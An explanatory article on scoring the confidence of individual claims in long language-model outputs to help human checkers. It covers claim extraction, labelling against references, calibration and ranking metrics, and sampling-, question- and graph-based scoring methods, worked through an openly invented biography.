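# Claim-level confidence in long AI outputs and its value for human checking

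## What a claim-level confidence report is

A claim-level confidence report lists each claim in a text written by a language model, with an estimated probability that the claim is correct. It is meant for people who have to check such texts but don't have time to check everything. Language models mix true and false claims in the same fluent prose, so a reader new to the subject has little to help tell them apart.

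Suppose a model writes five sentences about Ida Renholm, an invented marine biologist. They contain 25 statements, of which 18 are correct and 7 are wrong. A tool that scores the answer as a whole gives it 0.72, which is exactly the fraction of statements that are correct. But the score is little help to someone with ten minutes and a search engine, because it doesn't show which seven statements are wrong, and there are 480,700 possible combinations.

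Here is the same biography with a score for each statement. The crosses mark the errors, but a person checking the text would see only the scores.

| Sentence about | Statements and their scores |
|---|---|
| Her origins | born in 1931, 0.95; born on 14 March, 0.55; born in Bergen, 0.85; Norwegian, 0.98; marine biologist, 0.97 |
| Her studies | studied zoology, 0.92; at the University of Oslo, 0.88; graduated in 1954, 0.60; doctorate in 1961, 0.70; thesis on cold-water corals, 0.80 |
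| Her research | joined a marine institute, 0.90; joined it in 1963, 0.58; led expeditions to the Barents Sea, 0.82; led three of them, 0.35 ✗; described eleven new species, 0.30 ✗ |
| Her book | wrote a popular book, 0.93; published it in 1972, 0.79; wrote it about deep-sea reefs, 0.86; saw it translated into nine languages, 0.40 ✗; won a national prize for it, 0.87 ✗ |
| Her later life | married a painter, 0.45 ✗; had two children, 0.38; retired in 1996, 0.59 ✗; died in Tromsø, 0.84 ✗; died in 2008, 0.74 |

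A reader who checks the five lowest-scoring statements finds four of the seven errors, while five statements picked at random would contain 1.4 errors on average. But the statements about the prize and the death in Tromsø are both wrong, yet score above 0.8, and a reader working upwards from the lowest score would reach the last error only on the 18th check.

The proportions are realistic. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues had five models write short biographies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, made about 22 statements per biography, and 72% of those that could be checked objectively were correct.

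### Terms

A claim is a short statement, taken from an output, that can be true or false by itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) similarly gives a formal definition of an answer as a set of claims, each a coherent piece of content that someone could verify independently. Each claim has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a ground-truth label of 0 or 1. The sentence "She led three expeditions to the Barents Sea" contains two claims, that she led expeditions there and that there were three, and in the example one is right and the other is wrong.

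A unit is any piece of the output that receives its own score, such as a word, a named entity, a claim, a sentence, a step in a chain of reasoning or an object in a picture. Granularity is the size of that unit. Decomposition is the splitting of the output into units, which a language model usually does. Granularity matters because sentences are often partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. In the Renholm biography, three of the five sentences contain an error, so even a perfect sentence-level tool would leave the reader to check 15 claims to find 7 errors.

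A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the unit is more likely to be correct. Flagging a unit means marking it as worth checking because its score is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the example has five flags. Closed-box methods compute the score from the model's text alone, while open-box methods need the model's word probabilities or internal activations.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Renholm was born in Bergen in 1931" entails "Renholm was born in 1931", but the reverse does not hold. Specialised language models estimate the probability that one text entails another, and much of the field depends on those estimates. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) defines an output as correct if a trusted reference entails it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models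 using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treats two sentences as having the same meaning if each entails the other.

The checker is the person who verifies the output, and the checking budget is the number of checks, or the amount of time, they can spend on it. Budgets are tight because checking is slow. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour to verify biographies of roughly 110 to 150 words against Wikipedia, or about 4 dollars per biography. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, which checking should prevent.

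### The limits of a score for the whole answer

A single score for a long answer can mean two things, and neither helps much with checking. It may be the probability that everything in the answer is correct. Long answers seldom are entirely correct. By Mohri and Hashimoto's entailment standard, only about 30% of GPT-4's unedited biographies were. A low score is therefore normal and reflects little beyond the length of the text. Or the score may be the share of claims that are correct, as 0.72 is above. This is more informative, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The 25 scores in the Renholm table average exactly 0.72, which matches the share of correct claims, even though the score for the prize was too high and the score for the two children was too low.

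In real data too, a model's confidence can look reliable for whole answers and still be a poor guide to any particular claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models on three sets of questions and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy was consistently larger for claims than for whole answers. With one scoring method on biographies written by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the gap was 5.6 percentage points for whole answers and 10.0 for claims.

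Most earlier research on confidence methods dealt with answers of fewer than ten words, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LUQ*. Long free-form text was still a difficult case two years later, when Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) took it up in *IUQ*. Because of three features of long answers, running the short-answer methods on them is not enough.

Confidence is harder to score for long answers than for short ones, partly because long answers contain more facts. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) contrasts asking who wrote the novel *1984* with asking who George Orwell is. One score is enough for the first answer, which is either right or wrong, but the second contains many claims, some of which may be right and others wrong. Bakman and colleagues adapted 19 existing uncertainty estimation methods to long answers. They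 had some success when they turned each claim into its own question, but the methods still did noticeably worse than on short trivia questions.

Valid answers to the same question can also differ, especially when they are long. Many short-answer methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Even a one-word answer can vary harmlessly in wording ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and a biography can vary in much more than wording. Farquhar and colleagues noted that if a model regenerated the sentences of a biography, a new version might describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. That difference would reflect the model's uncertainty about the order of the facts and would not show whether it knew them.

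Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, separate three kinds of uncertainty that are mixed together in a model's word probabilities. Halfway through a sentence about Renholm's degree, the model's probabilities may be split between claims to make next (the year or the subject), between wordings ("degree" or "diploma"), or between versions of the fact itself (1954 or 1955). Only uncertainty about the fact bears on whether the claim is true, so a confidence score that combines all three will be low for plenty of accurate text.

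The remaining difficulty is that errors are confined to a few places. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that a few false claims can be hard to notice among many true ones, and methods that compare whole texts can miss them for the same reason. Two biographies of the same person agree on most facts, so they look alike even when they give different dates of death. Zhang and colleagues found that older similarity measures rated all pairs of long answers as highly similar. Errors are also spread unevenly through a text. In the biographies that Min and colleagues graded, accuracy fell towards the end, perhaps because the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and perhaps because early mistakes lead to later ones.

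Whole-answer scores can still help a checker choose between two answers or reject a bad one, but they don't show which sentences to look up. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, a simple measure of similarity between whole biographies did fairly well for a much cruder method. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of correct claims, against 0.74 for the best method that scored claims and averaged them.

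The remedy came from work on grading texts rather than from research on confidence. In 2023 Min and colleagues began grading biographies fact by fact, borrowing the idea of small content units from earlier work on summaries. Later that year Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LitCab*, traced each extracted claim back to the words it came from and averaged their probabilities to get a confidence for the claim. Methods designed specifically to score claims appeared from early 2024, including those of Mohri and Hashimoto and of Fadeeva and colleagues.

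### Ranking claims and giving honest probabilities

People want two things from a confidence score, and a method can provide either without the other. They may want it to rank the claims correctly, with the doubtful ones at the bottom. They may also want it to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are correct.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Pairing each correct claim in the Renholm biography with each wrong one gives 18 × 7 = 126 pairs. The correct claim scores higher in 101 of them, so the AUROC is 101/126, or about 0.80.

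Honesty of the numbers goes by the name of calibration. Formally, a method is calibrated if, for every value β, a claim with confidence β is correct with probability β. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting the scores into ten equal intervals between 0 and 1, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each, and averaging the gaps with weights for the number of claims:

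ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in interval b, and N is the total number of claims. The ideal result is zero. The result for the Renholm scores is 0.14, but it is based on only 25 claims, and a reliable estimate needs thousands.

Five claims from the biography are enough to show how the two measures differ. Three are correct and two are wrong, and two hypothetical methods score them.

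| Claim | Correct? | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | yes | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Graduated in 1954 | yes | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Published her book in 1972 | yes | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Married a painter | no | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Died in Tromsø | no | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Method A ranks the claims perfectly, since every correct claim scores above every wrong one. But its scores are far too low to be read as probabilities, averaging about 0.06 when 60% of the claims are correct. Method B in effect copies the whole-answer score of 0.60 onto every claim. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but useless for deciding which claims to check, because they all have the same score.

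Real methods come close to these extremes. On the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, Bouchard and colleagues tested a scorer based on PageRank, a measure of how central each claim is in a network of claims and repeated answers. Its AUROC was 0.77, near the best in the study, but its ECE was 0.71 because PageRank divides a total of 1 among everything in the network, leaving each claim with a very small score. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stated its confidence in its own claims in words, the ECE was much better, at 0.09, but the AUROC was only 0.61. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off on trivia questions. Its claim-level method gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.623, while a plain score from word probabilities had a worse ECE of 0.090 and a better AUROC of 0.765.

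Ranking matters more when a checker can check only a fixed number of claims, because it determines which claims come first. Calibration matters when the checker has to decide whether to stop. If twenty unchecked claims each have a well-calibrated score of 0.95, about one of them is probably wrong, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the text is for. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some claims with known labels, rescaling could turn Method A's scores into sensible probabilities without changing their order, but it could not make Method B's scores distinguish one claim from another.

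### Two separate questions

The value of claim-level reports depends on whether the scores can be used to find errors and whether people who see the scores check better than people who do not.

Researchers can answer the question about scores without involving a checker. They label the claims, compute AUROC and ECE, and compare methods. Most studies take this approach, even when their stated purpose is to help users. For example, Abbasli and colleagues present calibrated claim scores as a signal for people who must accept, reject or verify information, but they report no measure of people's decisions. To answer the question about people, researchers need to run experiments in which only some checkers see the scores, then count the errors each group catches.

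Accurate scores do not necessarily help people check. Checkers may ignore the flags, or spend all their time on flagged claims that prove to be correct. They may also assume that unflagged claims are correct, which would be a new source of overreliance. In the Renholm biography, that would mean accepting the claims about the prize and the death in Tromsø, which a careful reader without scores might have looked up. Unflagged errors are likely to persist, because a model that learned a falsehood in training can repeat it consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with such errors.

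## Splitting a long output into claims and labelling them

A tool has to find the claims in a text before it can score them, and researchers need labelled claims to test the scores. Language models now do most of the splitting and labelling, and their mistakes carry over into every later stage.

### From one sentence to a list of claims

Suppose the third sentence of the Renholm biography reads: "After her doctorate in 1961 she joined a marine institute in 1963, where she led three expeditions to the Barents Sea and described eleven new species, an outstanding record."

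The procedure starts by splitting the text, which standard language software can do by sentence. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that gives the model each sentence with some neighbouring sentences as context. Bakman and colleagues instead gave the model the entire answer, but had to split the results a second time because the first pass often left several claims together.

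A language model then extracts the claims. Bouchard and colleagues asked for one fact per line, normally a subject, a verb and an object, and gave worked examples. A model might split the Renholm sentence into seven claims: that she received a doctorate in 1961, joined a marine institute, joined it in 1963, led expeditions to the Barents Sea, led three of them, described eleven new species, and had an outstanding record. The two claims about expeditions overlap, so the fact and the number can be scored separately.

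Each claim must also make sense to someone who has not read the text, so "she led three of them" becomes "Ida Renholm led three expeditions to the Barents Sea". Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, also had the model restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison. Some sentences are ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a statement that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean both advances at both companies or one at each. Claimify discards such a sentence unless the context makes the meaning clear. When it adds words from the context, it usually puts them in square brackets, so a reader can see what the model inferred.

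The claim about an outstanding record is an opinion, so no search can settle it. Bouchard and colleagues used a separate prompt to sort claims into objective and subjective, treating words such as "important" and "significant" as signs of opinion. Claimify removes opinions before it splits the sentence into claims. This filtering matters a good deal for ordinary chatbot answers, because Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in a sample from Microsoft Copilot.

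Two claims are safe to merge only if each entails the other. The doctorate already appears in the biography's second sentence, so one copy can be deleted. But "led three expeditions" entails "led expeditions" and not the reverse. A tool that deleted every entailed claim would no longer separate whether the person led expeditions from how many they led.

Five claims remain, and the final step links each of them to its words in the text.

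| Claim | Words in the sentence |
|---|---|
| Ida Renholm joined a marine institute | "joined a marine institute" |
| Ida Renholm joined the marine institute in 1963 | "joined … in 1963" |
| Ida Renholm led expeditions to the Barents Sea | "led … expeditions to the Barents Sea" |
| Ida Renholm led three expeditions to the Barents Sea | "led three expeditions to the Barents Sea" |
| Ida Renholm described eleven new species | "described eleven new species" |

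A display needs these links to colour the right words, and a method that averages word probabilities needs them to average the right ones. Some words belong to two claims, so the display's designer has to choose which score to show for them. The links also reveal gaps in the list of claims. For example, no claim covers "where", the word that places the expeditions and the discoveries at the institute.

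Current models are good at splitting plain factual text into claims. Two members of Bouchard and colleagues' team checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the source, 13 that did not make sense alone and 3 omissions. People sometimes disagree about which claims a text contains. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators who identified claims in the same turns of dialogue had a mean F1 of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical lists. They were editing claims that a machine had proposed, which probably raised their agreement.

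### Which unit suits a checker

A long output can also be split into units other than claims, some of which are easier to produce. The choice of unit affects what a checker can do with a low confidence score.

| Unit | Example | What a low score lets the checker do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "three" | See exactly where the doubt lies | A word is true or false only as part of a claim |
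| Named entity | "Barents Sea" | Look up a name or place | Misses errors elsewhere, as when "led" should be "joined" |
| Claim | "Ida Renholm led three expeditions to the Barents Sea" | Look up one statement and settle it | Depends on good splitting |
| Sentence | The full sentence about her research | Read the doubtful passage in context | May require five separate checks |
| Paragraph | The whole biography | Decide whether to use the text at all | Does not locate the error |

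The choice of unit also changes how accurate a text appears to be. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, about 72% of the claims in the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies were correct, but only about 46% of the sentences were. This is mainly because a sentence counts as correct only if the reference supports everything in it, and these biographies had about five claims per sentence. In the Renholm biography, too, 72% of the claims were correct, but only two of the five sentences were.

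If errors fell at random, a sentence containing five claims would be entirely correct only about 19% of the time (0.72⁵). The observed 46% suggests that errors cluster in some sentences, although graders may also overlook small errors in long sentences. Bouchard and colleagues may have lowered the sentence figure by dropping opinions from the claims but not from the sentences, since an opinion that Wikipedia does not support could fail an otherwise accurate sentence. The 72% is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of the content is sound, and the 46% to someone who plans to copy sentences unchanged.

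Claims are also easier than sentences to grade consistently. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded, the two models' grades matched for 89 to 92% of claims and 82 to 85% of sentences.

### Labelling claims against a reference

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for labelling claims. Annotators corrected a machine-generated list of facts for each biography, and a different group labelled every fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that are supported.

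The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come close to meeting these assumptions. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of labels, depending on which model had written the text. But about 70% of the disagreements were over facts that really were debatable, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman, who had produced one music video, was "a producer". A fact labelled "not supported" can also be true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 such facts about little-known people and found that 3 were true.

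They also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true. One variant gave ChatGPT's biographies an average score of 58.7%, close to the human annotators' 58.3%, but it was much weaker on individual facts. Its F1 score for finding unsupported facts, which combines the share of them it caught with the share of facts it flagged that were really unsupported, was 70.5 out of 100. With ChatGPT as the grader, the F1 rose to 80.2, but the average score was almost seven points too high. An automatic grader can therefore rank models well while mislabelling many claims, and research on claim-level confidence depends on the individual labels.

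Wikipedia is a poor reference for many other subjects. In 2024 Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks answers with web search. LongFact's questions about particular objects cover 38 topics. SAFE splits an answer into facts, rewrites vague references and discards facts irrelevant to the question. It then sends several Google queries for each remaining fact and has a language model judge the results. Bakman and colleagues took their labels from SAFE.

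Most later graders keep this design and repair parts of it. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) introduces BAFE, which agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does. In one example, repetitive search snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. BAFE sent a single query, processed the top five results more carefully and got the answer right. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences as context. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. VeriFastScore is a small model that extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when its confidence is already high and otherwise reads longer passages instead of snippets. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained agent, partly because graders that handle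 claims separately repeat many of the same searches.

These repairs leave open what a label should mean. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. When they removed such claims, the measured accuracy of models that answered at length fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. In their comparison of five ways of training models to be more factual, the choice of evidence source or grading model changed the results more than any of the five did.

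Niwa and colleagues returned to human labels. Three professional annotators used preselected websites to judge each of 1,913 claims from answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. They gave every label a reference date because 46% of the questions had answers that could change. They also recorded whether each claim directly answered the question. Only a quarter did, and all six language models tested were worse at verifying those claims than supplementary ones. The labels cost about 7.50 dollars per claim. At that price, labelling a biography with 22 claims would cost 165 dollars, compared with the 4 dollars that Min and colleagues paid, so automatic graders are likely to remain the norm.

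### How often automatic labels are right

Published agreement rates between automatic graders and people run from about 75% to 90%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with two graduate students on 200 biographical claims. The model's labels matched the two students' labels 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students' labels matched each other only 73.0% of the time. *Peerify* (2026), which deals with claims in peer reviews, reports that automatic labels matched a human consensus on 271 of 300 claims, or 90.3%. A consensus varies less than one person's judgment, which may explain some of the difference.

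When an automatic verifier disagrees with a human, the human is sometimes wrong. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts re-examined 30 claims where an automatic verifier had contradicted the label in an existing dataset. Without knowing which label was which, they sided with the verifier 28 times. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used an automatic procedure to search fact-checking benchmarks for ambiguous or wrong labels, and flagged 344 of 1,749 items for manual review.

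Graders often have to label claims without good evidence, which is a more serious problem for confidence research. One good passage is enough to show that a claim is supported, but finding none may only mean that the search went badly. In 70% of the mistakes that Min and colleagues examined from their ChatGPT grader, the retrieved passages had no direct evidence for or against the claim. Even Niwa and colleagues' annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of claims, more than twice the 13% they refuted. A grader with only two labels has to count such claims as unsupported.

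Wrong labels limit how good any scorer can appear. Suppose, for example, that a scorer ranks every true claim above every false one, and that every "supported" label is right but three in ten "unsupported" labels are wrong. The scorer's measured AUROC would be about 0.85 instead of 1, because three in ten of the claims counted as errors would be true claims that it rightly scored high. Comparing scorers on the same labels is safer than relying on absolute figures, but the comparison can still favour a scorer that makes the same mistakes as the grader.

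### How splitting fails

A claim extracted without its context can be false even when the original statement is true. In a hypothetical example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes John Smith supporting government regulations during a podcast on electric cars. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find Smith opposing regulation of something else. Metropolitansky and Larson checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all the relevant context added. Across four extraction methods and two search engines, the verdicts differed for 11.5 to 13.5% of claims.

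Adding context to claims can also introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) found that VeriScore's claims stood alone better than those of other methods but sometimes contained information that was not in the source. Metropolitansky and Larson had found almost no such additions, with 99.2% of VeriScore's claims following from the sentence, its context and the question, so the result seems to depend on the texts and the judge. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitter can turn a wrong statement into a correct claim, for example by changing a birth date. The claim would then deserve its high score, but the text would still give the reader the wrong date.

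Claims can also become too small to be worth checking. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two sensible claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson show that it could be split further, down to "California exists". Splitting this finely produces a long list with many near-certain entries. From the same Copilot answers, one method in their comparison extracted 27,717 claims and another only 7,420. Trivial claims also inflate the share of claims that are correct. Adding five of them would raise the Renholm biography from 72% to 77% correct with no change to its text.

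Omissions are harder to notice because a missing claim gets no score, so its words carry no flag. VeriScore, the most selective extractor in Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, covered only 56% of the verifiable details in the text. SAFE covered 87%, but it also extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that contained no factual claim. Claimify covered 88% and extracted claims from such sentences far less often, though its own developers ran the test, with GPT-4o as both extractor and judge. A display could reduce the danger by marking text that no claim covers, so that readers do not assume unscored text is probably fine.

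Even when every claim is split out and labelled correctly, the labels can mislead, because true claims may together give a false impression. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that correctly reports that she became queen and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but never explains how she regained it. No claim is false, so a perfect scorer would flag nothing. For this reason, they advise against using FActScore on writing that may deceive by implication.

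Other errors are in how statements are connected. Every claim from the Renholm sentence could be true even if she had led the expeditions before she joined the institute. Restoring time and cause, as Niwa and colleagues do, would help here because it could produce the claim that she led them while working there. It is less likely to help when the connection is only implied, for example when a sentence about the institute losing its funding in 1996 is followed by one about Renholm retiring that year.

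Claims can also depend on one another. If Renholm never wrote a popular book, the claims about its date, subject, translations and prize are also wrong, so a single check would settle all five. A list of separate scores doesn't show these dependencies, and this omission matters more in chains of reasoning, where most steps rely on earlier ones.

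## Scoring claims by asking the model again

A language model tends to repeat a fact it has learned well each time someone asks, but the details it invents often change between answers. Sampling-based scorers therefore collect several answers to the same question and give a claim a higher score the more the answers agree with it. These closed-box methods don't need the model's word probabilities, so they also work on commercial models that hide them.

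Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Egyptian king Ramesses IV. A model's answers often agreed that he was the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty but gave different dates for his reign. His place in the dynasty is therefore more likely to be right than the dates.

Answers differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, repeated answers are almost identical, so comparing them reveals little. Zhang and colleagues found that their scores tracked accuracy better as they raised the temperature, but only up to a point. They suspect that above that point, the answers varied so much that too few supported any given sentence.

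### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The simplest scorer starts with m new answers to the original question. For each claim in the original answer, an entailment model estimates the probability that each new answer entails the claim. The score is the average:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ p_e(y_j, s)

Here s is the claim, y_j is the j-th new answer, and p_e(y_j, s) is the probability that y_j entails s.

Suppose the Renholm biography had a sixth sentence: "She edited a journal of marine biology for fourteen years." It contains two claims, that she edited the journal and that she did so for fourteen years. The model writes five new biographies, with these results:

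| New biography | What it has about the journal | "Edited a journal" | "For fourteen years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edited it for fourteen years | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Edited it for nine years | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Edited it for over a decade | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Edited it for twenty years | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Average | | 0.77 | 0.27 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the second claim gets a flag, so the checker knows to look up how long she edited the journal. Some researchers use yes-or-no judgments instead of probabilities and score each claim by the share of answers that support it, which would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2 here.

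The third biography doesn't mention the journal, and scoring methods treat such omissions differently. Suppose the entailment model gives a probability of 0.10 that this biography entails the first claim, 0.02 that it contradicts the claim, and 0.88 that it does neither. The simplest method uses the entailment probability, 0.10, as the score, so the omission counts against the claim. LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, ignores the "neither" category and divides 0.10 by the sum of 0.10 and 0.02, which gives 0.83. A third method uses the probability that the biography doesn't contradict the claim, which is 0.98.

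Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on two sets of questions, and plain entailment ranked claims best for every model on both sets. A fact's absence from some of a model's answers therefore seems to be a useful sign of doubt, but it also causes false alarms. A true but minor fact that only two in five of the model's biographies include will score about 0.4, however reliably the model gives it when asked directly.

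LUQ-Atomic is a variant of LUQ that scores claims instead of sentences. For all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, its scores correlated more strongly than LUQ's with the accuracy of whole answers. With the open model Yi-34B-Chat, for example, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy strengthened from −0.74 to −0.80. The researchers caution that this comparison may make LUQ-Atomic look better than it is, because both it and the grader used ChatGPT to split the text.

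### Matching a claim to its nearest counterpart

Entailment models are less reliable on long texts. LUQ-Pair, another variant by Zhang and colleagues, therefore splits the new answers as well. It compares each unit of the original with every unit of a new answer and keeps only the best match:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ max η(s′, s)

The maximum is over all units s′ in the j-th new answer, and η measures agreement, for example by entailment probability or similarity of meaning. For the claim about fourteen years, the best match in the second biography would probably be its statement about nine years, and the rest of that biography would not affect the score. However, matching can miss support that comes only from two sentences combined.

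Zhang and colleagues found that matching strengthened the correlation with accuracy by 0.01 to 0.03. When Bouchard and colleagues scored individual sentences, however, comparing them with whole answers beat matching on biographies for all five models, by 0.02 to 0.08 in AUROC. On science and geography questions, matching did better for three of the five models, but by less than 0.01.

### Turning a claim into a question

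A more direct way to test a claim is to ask the model about it. In the long-form version of semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, a language model first writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the claim itself serves as a fourth answer. The method groups answers that entail each other and computes the entropy of the groups:

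H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. A claim's uncertainty is the average result over its questions.

For the claim about fourteen years, the question might be "How many years did Ida Renholm edit the journal?" Suppose the new answers are nine, fourteen and twenty. Counting the original claim, two of the four answers agree and the other two each differ, so the entropy is 1.04, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four answers. Because the question makes the model address the subject, it no longer matters whether other biographies mention the fact.

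The grouping can still go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain. But on 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 people, the method detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

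Bakman and colleagues compared two ways of using such questions. One scores the original claim as if it were the model's answer to the question. The other has the model generate a new answer, scores that answer, and assigns the highest possible uncertainty if it disagrees with the claim. The second method generally worked better. Averaging over five questions per claim also worked better than using one, with few exceptions.

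Bouchard and colleagues generalised the approach to other measures of agreement:

c(s) = (1/m) Σ η(a_0, a_j)

Here a_0 is the model's first answer to the question and a_1 to a_m are further answers. The formula doesn't include the claim itself. If the model answered "twenty years" every time, the claim of fourteen years would get a high score, even though every answer contradicted it. Including the claim among the answers, or checking for disagreement as Bakman's team did, reduces this problem.

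### Building a graph of claims and answers

The remaining family of methods also uses the relations between claims. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, had a model write several answers and split them into claims. The model then merged the lists one at a time, adding a claim only if nothing already on the combined list entailed it. Finally, it judged which answers entailed which claims, and each entailment it found became a line in a graph connecting the answer to the claim.

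A claim's score is its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is. The simplest measure, degree centrality, counts the claim's lines, which is the same as counting the answers that support it. Closeness centrality also takes account of what else those answers contain. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues used, it is

closeness(s) = (m + 2(n − 1)) / Σ dist(s, v)

where m is the number of answers, n is the number of claims, and dist(s, v) is the number of lines on the shortest path from claim s to another point v. The numerator is the smallest total distance possible, because a claim is at least one line from every answer and two lines from every other claim.

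Suppose five answers contain eleven different claims, one of which appears in all five. Claims A and B each appear in two answers, so counting gives both a score of 0.4. The answers containing A include eight of the other ten claims, while those containing B include only three. The smallest possible total distance is 25. A's total is 35 and B's is 45, so their closeness scores are 25/35 = 0.71 and 25/45 = 0.56. A scores higher because it appears alongside more of the other claims.

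It isn't obvious that this makes A more likely to be true, and Jiang and colleagues tested it. Closeness did best, with an average relative gain of 6.8% over existing methods in AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking). The advantage has been smaller in later work. When Fan and colleagues compared closeness with counting on six models, closeness had a higher average AUROC on biographies (0.841 against 0.833) but a lower one on LongFact (0.714 against 0.723).

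### Comparing the families

Bouchard and colleagues tested scorers from all four families on the same material. Five models responded to 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model then answered every prompt ten more times. For the question-based scorers, the models answered one question about each claim, then answered it five more times. The team used matching only for sentences, because matching claims would have taken too much computation.

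The table gives the AUROC of the best claim-level scorer in each family.

| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: graph | Biographies: questions | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: graph | Science and geography: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
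| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The best result in each setting was between 0.67 and 0.80. A wrong claim scores higher than a correct one in about a fifth of pairs at 0.80 and about a third at 0.67. These scores can help a checker decide where to start, but a high score can't replace a check when an error would be serious.

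In all ten settings, plain entailment was within 0.01 of the best scorer and had the highest AUPRC. The graph therefore added almost nothing to the ranking for these models and questions. Scores for whole sentences, with best AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.72, were less useful than scores for claims.

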